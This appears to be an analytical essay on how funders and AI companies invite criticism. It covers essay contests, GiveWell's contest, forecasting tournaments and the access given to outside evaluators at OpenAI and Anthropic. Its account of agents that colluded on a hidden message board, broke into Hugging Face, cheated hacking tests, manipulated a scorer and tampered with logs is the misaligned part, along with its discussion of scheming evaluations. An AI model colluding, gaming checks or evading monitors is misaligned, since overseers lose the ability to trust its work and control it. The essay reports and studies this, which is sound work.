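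Outside the contest, the funder also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts had predicted risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another, in a four-stage process that Hadshar describes. The superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

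Nobody at the institute had written them for the contest, and the tournament ended before the contest began. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, although in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. As with Nielsen's essay the year before, a sponsor gave a prize to a challenge that its program had not prompted.

### Weak arguments or unmoved judges?

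After the announcement, a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. The organizer replied that the funder had no single view, and that the entries had not collectively changed even the judges' views "a ton". Another reader was upset that the prizes made the funder appear less concerned about AI just when the danger was becoming urgent. A third did not know how to use the results because the judges had not said which arguments in each essay they found convincing.

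The judges may have responded as they did because the essays were weak. It is also possible that no essay would have changed their minds, perhaps because their work depended on the belief under attack.

The judges' published probabilities rule out an innocent version of the second explanation, that they started out too confident for a good argument to move them far. A judge who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent should drop to about 8 percent after reading an argument that is three times as likely to arise if the danger is unreal as if it is real. A judge who dropped only to 18 percent would be treating the argument as just 1.14 times as likely. So the judges either thought the essays were weak evidence, already knew the arguments, or resisted them.

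The funder could have tested this by giving the same essays to readers with no stake in AI grants and recording everyone's probabilities before and after reading. It did not run that test, but it paid for a similar one.

Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute to bring together people who disagreed about AI. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants, who were all subject experts. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent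 31.

At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic saw a 0.10 percent chance. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, so the two groups remained almost as far apart as before. It is unclear whether the arguments caused even these changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

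Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theory could predict the future. They said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter. One of the best they identified was an independent evaluator concluding that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, but even that was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

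Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Its results make self-interest a less convincing explanation for how Open Philanthropy's judges responded. The superforecasters had no AI grants to defend and read far more than a contest judge would read about one essay, yet they hardly changed their views. Nearly everyone who does not already agree with a written argument on this subject seems to treat it as weak evidence. Che and Kartik's model predicts this when evidence is imprecise. Self-interest may still have contributed, because people with careers in AI safety have a reason to find skeptical arguments weak.

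The two questions may also have been a poor guide to what the funder needed to know. One judge put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent and another at about 50, yet both worked for an organization that made AI safety one of its priorities. An essay that persuaded the second judge to adopt the first's estimate would have been a great success under the contest's rules but would have left the case for the grants intact. Some of the skeptics in the collaboration held that even a 1 percent risk was high, and one thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. To object to the premise of the AI program, a critic would need to argue that the risk is negligible or that grants cannot reduce it, and the contest's questions did not cover whether grants can reduce it.

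### GiveWell's narrower contest

GiveWell's own contest, Change Our Mind, held in the autumn of 2022, had a much narrower target. GiveWell asked only for mistakes in its existing cost-effectiveness analyses, the spreadsheets that estimate how much good a donation does. A critique had to imply a change of roughly 10 percent or more in the estimate for some program. GiveWell excluded suggestions of new programs and arguments that rested only on intuition.

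Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, objected to the contest's name in a comment on *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (Arjmand, 2022). He wrote that GiveWell was really asking people to "check your working". Plant wanted GiveWell to measure a program's benefits by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, and his group had estimated that treating depression with therapy did about nine times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Nothing in the contest allowed him to argue for this change in method.

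Arjmand, who worked at GiveWell, replied that its researchers could compare narrow critiques fairly in the time they had. They were about to divide a large sum among programs they already supported, and a proposal for a completely different approach was unlikely to affect that year's decisions.

GiveWell already had an example of criticism it could use when it launched Change Our Mind. Plant and two colleagues had published a critique of its deworming analysis, which won $1,000 in the general criticism contest and which GiveWell said had helped inspire its own. GiveWell gave their institute another $20,000 for the critique and expected to cut its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30 percent. That same year, Plant was still waiting for a public response to a deeper objection, based on his group's work on life satisfaction. GiveWell had given the group draft reports explaining why it was less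 optimistic about the method, but it was behind schedule in publishing them. One pair of cases can't show whether the depth of the objections or their quality explains the difference, but the pair fits the theory that sponsors act fastest on what they can check.

Entrants were also much more likely to win money than in the other contests. GiveWell received 49 eligible entries and paid for all of them: $20,000 each for two, $5,000 each for eight, and $500 each for the other 39, for a total of $99,500.

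Noah Haber won one of the first prizes with an argument about uncertainty. If GiveWell ranks programs by its best estimates, and some estimates are much less reliable than others, some programs will reach the top only because GiveWell overestimated them. These will tend to be the programs with the less reliable estimates, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Haber proposed estimating a full range for each program and ranking by a figure near the bottom, such as the 20th percentile. This was a strategy objection, because it would have changed how GiveWell chooses among charities. It was eligible under a scope written for repairs because Haber could present it as a flaw in the spreadsheets.

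A year later, GiveWell replied in detail in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It argued that its researchers already guard against the curse by marking down doubtful figures, and that a second penalty at the end would overcorrect. For example, they reduce the reported effect of deworming on adult income by nearly 90 percent. GiveWell rejected Haber's ranking rule but agreed to publish ranges for important figures. It expected no large change in its grants. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that it might never learn whose method was better, since nobody observes the true values. A GiveWell researcher later acknowledged that the organization had still not published some of the promised ranges.

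Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for an analysis of programs that chlorinate drinking water. GiveWell expected the analysis to change the estimate for one such program by 5 to 10 percent, which is at or below the threshold that entrants were supposed to meet. GiveWell did not expect any entry to add a charity to its list or remove one. The contest still produced about 100 separate suggestions, which a researcher logged and ranked.

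A lower estimate would probably have hurt the charities that ran the program being evaluated, while GiveWell's staff could accept the correction and feel proud of having asked for it. At least for GiveWell, then, the experience does not support the idea that specific criticism is the kind that hurts an organization.

Bates also won an honorable mention in this contest, for a total of $55,000 from three contests in about a year. Two of the prizes were for work on GiveWell's models, and all three rewarded a similar skill, which was taking apart a sponsor's calculation and adding the uncertainty it had left out. Critics, like the best bug hunters, can get good at finding the kind of fault that sponsors know how to reward.

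### The AI 2027 scenario

A forecast with dates is open to a different kind of criticism because it can eventually be checked against events. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes vastly more capable than people by the end of 2027. The group announced prizes on its website for the best alternative scenarios. It is unclear how much it eventually paid, or whether any of the money went to people who attacked its model.

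The AI Futures Project also made public bets with critics and asked for more. A bet has an advantage over an essay prize because a skeptic who is right doesn't have to persuade a judge, and collects the money even if the sponsor still disagrees. But bets only work for claims that can be settled by a measurement on a set date, so they suit "AI will not be able to do this by 2027" much better than "nobody should publish stories like this".

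Critics generally thought the invitation was sincere. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the effort to get people to propose rival models, and called the story's happier ending wildly optimistic. MIRI thinks the danger is greater than most researchers do. Another critic, who examined the group's timelines model in detail, reported that Eli Lifland, who helped build it, had checked the critique for errors, accepted some of its points and promised several changes to the write-up. Lifland still disagreed about method and philosophy, and the criticism again led to fixes without changing the main approach.

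The larger revision came from comparing the scenario with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, they wrote, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other causes of delay. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, a pace at which developments that the scenario fits into three years would take four. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, and their central claim held up better in its first year than many critics expected.

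### The prized arguments in late 2026

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. By the autumn of 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

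Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also scored forecasts against the following period, the 18 months up to October 2026, and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd included his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

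This weakens the tournament as a challenge to Open Philanthropy, because the skeptics in the follow-up project had relied on the assumption that the world changes slowly. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. But the superforecasters' errors about speed do not show that they were wrong about danger. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on all the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, since both groups had also forecast climate technology, weapons and other subjects. More questions resolve in 2030.

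The essay on interest rates looks weaker than it did in 2023. It may have correctly described what investors expected, and most of the 30 years it covers are still ahead. But the essay mattered to a funder only if investors were likely to know better than people who expected rapid progress, and those people have predicted the speed of progress well so far. If Open Philanthropy had cut its AI budget because of the essay, it would have done so just before AI began to advance faster than almost every forecast. In hindsight, its judges were right to be reluctant to change their views on timing, though they may have been lucky.

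If the judges were wrong about the timing of AI progress, they more likely expected it too late than too early. None of the six prizes went to an essay arguing that it would come sooner, although the rules allowed one. Perhaps nobody submitted a good case for faster progress, or perhaps judges who were looking for challenges to a belief in dangerous AI found denials more striking than arguments that the belief didn't go far enough. It is impossible to tell which without the 129 losing entries.

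Pope's, Wheaton's and Freitas-Groff's arguments concern what AI would do once it was powerful, so the speed of progress doesn't test them. Cohen's argument covers AI that learns by imitation. Todd lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, among the four main drivers of recent progress. Cohen could therefore be right about AI that imitates, but the argument applies less to the systems companies now build.

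## AI companies: what invited reviewers say and what arrives by other routes

Anyone can enter an essay contest with only public information. An AI company can give invited reviewers much better evidence by letting them examine unreleased models, read training records and question staff. In return, the reviewers accept terms that the company mostly sets, and those terms affect how fundamental their objections can be.

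### What OpenAI asks assessors to question

In 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside review: tests of its models for dangerous abilities, examinations of its methods for measuring risk, and trials in which specialists used the models on tasks from their own fields. In September 2026, it published a more ambitious plan by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. The plan sets out four areas to assess and seven principles for the work. Ahmad says access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

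Many of those assumptions belong to what OpenAI calls a safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks. In one of the four areas, assessors check whether the evidence supports the safety case, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting around restrictions. In another, they try to defeat safeguards with jailbreaks and check whether the safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI also wants assessors to test how agents behave toward access controls and other barriers under realistic conditions.

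This goes well beyond a bug bounty, because an assessor can conclude that an entire training run is too dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI does not yet claim to meet that standard.

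If an assessor found that no available evidence could support a safety case for any model above a certain strength, OpenAI would have to stop building stronger models or give up its own standard. A review program limited to evidence could therefore produce an objection to the company's premises, even though nobody had asked the assessor whether the company should exist.

The principles also give a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and let it request redactions. Both make sense for an unpatched flaw that criminals could use. But a delay can weaken an objection to strategy. If an assessor decides that a training run should stop, and the public learns this a month after the run ends, only the company could have acted on the advice in time.

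### "Employee-like access"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access."

The pilot OpenAI announced in November includes Apollo Research, Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of their terms, which differ considerably.

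| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
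| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and chose good evaluators, but he concluded that it did not fulfill Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. A consultant who helps researchers debug a training run may well make the model safer, but has little reason to ask whether the run should happen.

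Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Employees who aren't on the list would therefore have to identify themselves to their employer first, which is likely to discourage those with the most unwelcome objections much more than an engineer who wants to correct a technical detail.

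Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it, such as that a monitoring system had been off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limited the findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

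Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. This restriction could keep the public from seeing some of the best evidence for an objection to a company's fundamental premises. A model that a company is afraid to release is probably better evidence about the dangers of building stronger AI than any model on sale.

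Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over OpenAI, and can also bring it disputes about access. The committee could press for a change in response to a disturbing report even if the public never read it, but outsiders would struggle to judge whether the committee had responded well.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the list. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and a first attempt may reasonably start small.

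Apollo and OpenAI were quarreling publicly within weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the group's full scope as "one part of one model's training". According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterization of the access the company had intended to give Apollo initially. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued.

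Apollo had agreed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests did not bring out such behavior, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one part of one model's training would help mainly with the first claim, and might not settle even that. Nightingale's researchers judged the access insufficient to assess the claims. Chen's use of the word "initial" leaves open whether OpenAI would widen the access later.

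Apollo joined the pilot even though it had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Joining may be sensible, since partial access can reveal more than none and a participant can ask for more. But it also gives Apollo access that it could lose.

### What invited reviewers concluded

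The most detailed outside review of an AI incident so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment and reported that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

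Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days working together on ways to get the automated scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

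These findings are much more alarming than most bug reports, and someone could use them to argue that nobody should build such agents. But the investigators' assignment was to establish what the agents did and why. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent the behavior from happening again.

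METR has called for broader investigations after incidents like this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR's call is a strategy objection to how AI companies handle incidents, and METR made it after accepting a much narrower assignment itself.

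Reviews of single models tend to be more reassuring. In July 2026, Apollo Research found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried a "substantially higher risk" of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, according to its *Scheming research*. Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

The comparison is useful to a company that has already released the earlier models, but it does not test whether those models were safe enough. Suppose each new model is 20 percent riskier than the last, and reviewers count only an increase of 50 percent or more as substantial. Five models in a row would pass, and the fifth would be about 2.5 times as risky as the model before the first. Reviewers can answer the comparative question correctly every time without anyone examining the assumption that the earlier models were safe enough.

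The Hugging Face attack began two days before Apollo published this finding about GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model involved was a different one, and OpenAI afterward cut off access to it even for its own researchers. The finding could therefore be right and still be of little use in judging the largest danger inside the company at the time. Besides the objection that tests of a finished model come too late, Apollo Research later argued that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

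METR had reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol too. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version of it and its raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. METR (2026) disclosed that its staff worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers can take these restrictions into account, but they cannot see what a reviewer left out because OpenAI seemed unlikely to approve it.

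Invited reviewers had objected to strategy before 2026. After a hurried test of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, METR wrote that testing a model's abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR was criticizing a practice in which it took part. OpenAI's later decision to let evaluators study training at least partly answers that objection, although the Hugging Face attack gave the company a more urgent reason.

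METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In its 2025 review of the company's first sabotage risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. METR was checking an argument Anthropic had written, so most of its advice was about how to improve that argument.

In November 2026, a METR report examined how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report prompted some people to call for regulation of AI that builds better AI. People who had no agreement with the company used METR's evidence to draw their own conclusions about what the law should allow, without METR having to tell Anthropic to stop.

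METR's October 2026 test of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents found gaps that called mostly for repairs.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, tested an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. He later said that it would help with almost any harmful request and that the safety measures he saw were inadequate. By his account, he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, and the company then removed him from the testing program. OpenAI could reasonably object to a tester discussing a confidential project outside the agreed channel, but the board was responsible for overseeing the company.

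Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI did ask one unusually fundamental question about its strategy. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch might accelerate competition in AI. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce this effect. OpenAI published this unwelcome forecast but released the model without the further six-month delay.

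An advisory council can go further and recommend against a product. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a board of outside experts on the ethics of AI. In 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project amid public criticism.

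Both recommendations were strategy objections, since Axon could accept them and still sell police equipment. The armed drones were apparently much closer to the chief executive's ambitions. The board got its objection heard inside the company, but only the public dispute stopped the project.

### What critics said without an invitation

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They rejected the premise that companies could safely leave the speed of this work to competition. They did not ask their employers to stop making AI, so for the companies this was a strategy objection.

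The letter was better suited to the government than to a critique program, because a company could agree with all of it and still be unable to slow its rivals down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman also said no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards.

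Two of the companies have since held back some training. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold but continued smaller ones, and said this was not a pause on all research, training or products. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first stage of training a new top model, until at least January 2027. The letter may have contributed to these decisions, but so may the Hugging Face attack and pressure from governments.

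A much harsher objection came on November 18, in a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said it warned the public about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did. The Next Web reported that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

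This was an objection to a fundamental premise. Anthropic's founders justified entering the race partly by arguing that if powerful AI was coming anyway, companies that cared about safety should be among the leaders. If Anthropic is not safe, or if it makes the race more dangerous, that justification fails. The statement also names a specific company and a decision made in a particular month. By November 24, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

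Many people were willing to endorse the objection, but that does not show it is correct. The range of signers makes it harder to dismiss as one faction's view, although people can call a company hypocritical for opposite reasons. Someone who wants faster progress may dislike the warnings, while a safety researcher may dislike the race.

Also on November 24, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought engineers could fix the problem, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

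People who agreed about the danger therefore objected at all three levels, from asking for better controls to demanding that training end. Axios did not report how many people held each view, so the article is evidence that some employees at these companies have premise objections, but not that most of the worried employees do.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic thereby accepted that if a model can cause harm while only employees use it, refusing to sell it is not enough, and the company would have to control it better or not build it. But neither company agreed to stop training.

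Employees who object can have considerable influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to document one case of such pressure. A company loses nothing if it fails to persuade an essay writer, but it cannot easily replace its best researchers if they leave.

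Employees also take risks that outsiders do not. In October 2026, OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and that the company replied with a memo to staff and a public statement. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued that the case showed the danger of self-policing.

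The firings do not by themselves prove that OpenAI punished criticism, since a company can have other reasons to fire a critic. But colleagues who cannot tell the real reason may become more cautious. A confidential reporting channel would not reassure them much if the people who investigated the company's worst incident had just lost their jobs.

### Amodei's proposals

A chief executive can question a company's direction without entering a contest or risking dismissal by a manager. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for companies that build the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one.

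The waiting period is the most direct challenge to Anthropic's own pace. EconoTimes reported that the company had begun requiring its researchers to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model. Amodei was therefore asking for a legally required wait roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic had chosen for itself.

The difference makes economic sense. A company that waits 90 days alone gives its competitors a three-month advantage, while a law that covers all of them puts each at much less of a disadvantage. Someone can sincerely believe that everybody should slow down and still refuse to do it alone. But this reasoning is also convenient, because a company can use it to justify racing for as long as the law does not pass. The November statement accused Anthropic of nearly this.

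Amodei raised a strategy objection, since he questioned how fast the industry should move and who should be able to stop it. He opposes a general pause and did not propose that Anthropic stop building frontier models. Acting on his objection would still constrain Anthropic heavily, because the company would have to wait between models and the government could forbid a training run it wanted to do.

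David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. But an executive's self-interest does not make a proposal wrong, and a required delay would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to use.

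The proposal could also change critique programs by giving evaluators legal rights that a company could not withdraw. Evaluators could then send the government any objections that the company ignored. But if the law required them only to assess whether each training run met a safety standard, whether anyone should try to build such AI would still be a question for politicians and voters.

### Does this mean the programs failed?

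In 2026, objections to AI companies' fundamental premises reached the companies mainly through public statements and the press, while their invited reviewers mostly wrote about model behavior and the quality of safeguards. This pattern could appear even if the companies' critique programs did not filter out fundamental criticism.

Many critics want an audience that a company cannot give them. The employees who signed the July letter wanted the government to act, and the November statement appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when investors were paying attention. Even a well-received private report to the company would not have served either purpose. Publicity also makes critics harder to ignore, as the Axon board's resignations showed.

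An evaluator who spent six days at OpenAI arguing that it should stop developing frontier AI would waste access that few people have. Protesters can make that argument without the access METR's investigators had to the agents' messages to one another. Even an evaluator who privately opposes frontier AI might do more for that cause by establishing what happened.

Wanting to be invited back gives evaluators another reason to stay within their scope. METR and Apollo have both worked with OpenAI repeatedly, and their influence depends partly on doing so. They may soften a conclusion or avoid a question that would end the relationship. This dependence does not silence them completely, since they have published objections to short tests and limited access. But those objections are also requests for more access, which evaluators would want whatever they thought of the company's premises.

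Evaluators can also use both routes. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate, where no company defines the scope. The same person can write a careful report about one model and separately argue for new laws. Counting only the report would miss the broader criticism, though the testimony alone might not show how much the evaluator learned as an invited reviewer.

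Comparing a thousand signatures with six people from Apollo shows very little about which route makes people more willing to object, because everyone who signs a statement against a company agrees with it by definition, while evaluators are chosen because they can investigate particular questions. It would be fairer to ask the same people, under the same promise of anonymity, what they had concluded and how much of it they had put in their reports.

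This does not show that the programs are adequate. Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, partly by arguing that the industry can keep itself safe with help from outside organizations such as Apollo. If a company offers its reviewers as a substitute for public oversight, the questions it does not let them ask matter much more. OpenAI also said that it wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions, a more demanding goal than finding bugs.

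Reactions to criticism also give some support to the view that specific complaints hurt more than general ones. The heads of rival companies publicly endorsed slowing down in general, and Altman told the Security Council that no catastrophic risk was acceptable. But OpenAI's research chief publicly rebuked Apollo over which records its evaluators could see.

Specificity cannot be the whole explanation, because these leaders did not endorse the demand to stop training altogether. Slowing down would leave their companies in business and may even help them if competitors have to slow down too. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned run was also specific and presumably costly. The companies have so far been most comfortable with criticism that is broad, shared by their rivals and compatible with continuing to build AI.

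There would be better evidence that a program had failed if its terms had stopped a reviewer from pursuing an important question. METR's case comes close, because METR thinks investigators should examine a company's remedies but could not do so after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's complaint about its scope could be another example if OpenAI does not widen the access. Both cases concern how thoroughly outsiders can check OpenAI's safety claims, and an evaluator could win both arguments without questioning whether the company should build the models.
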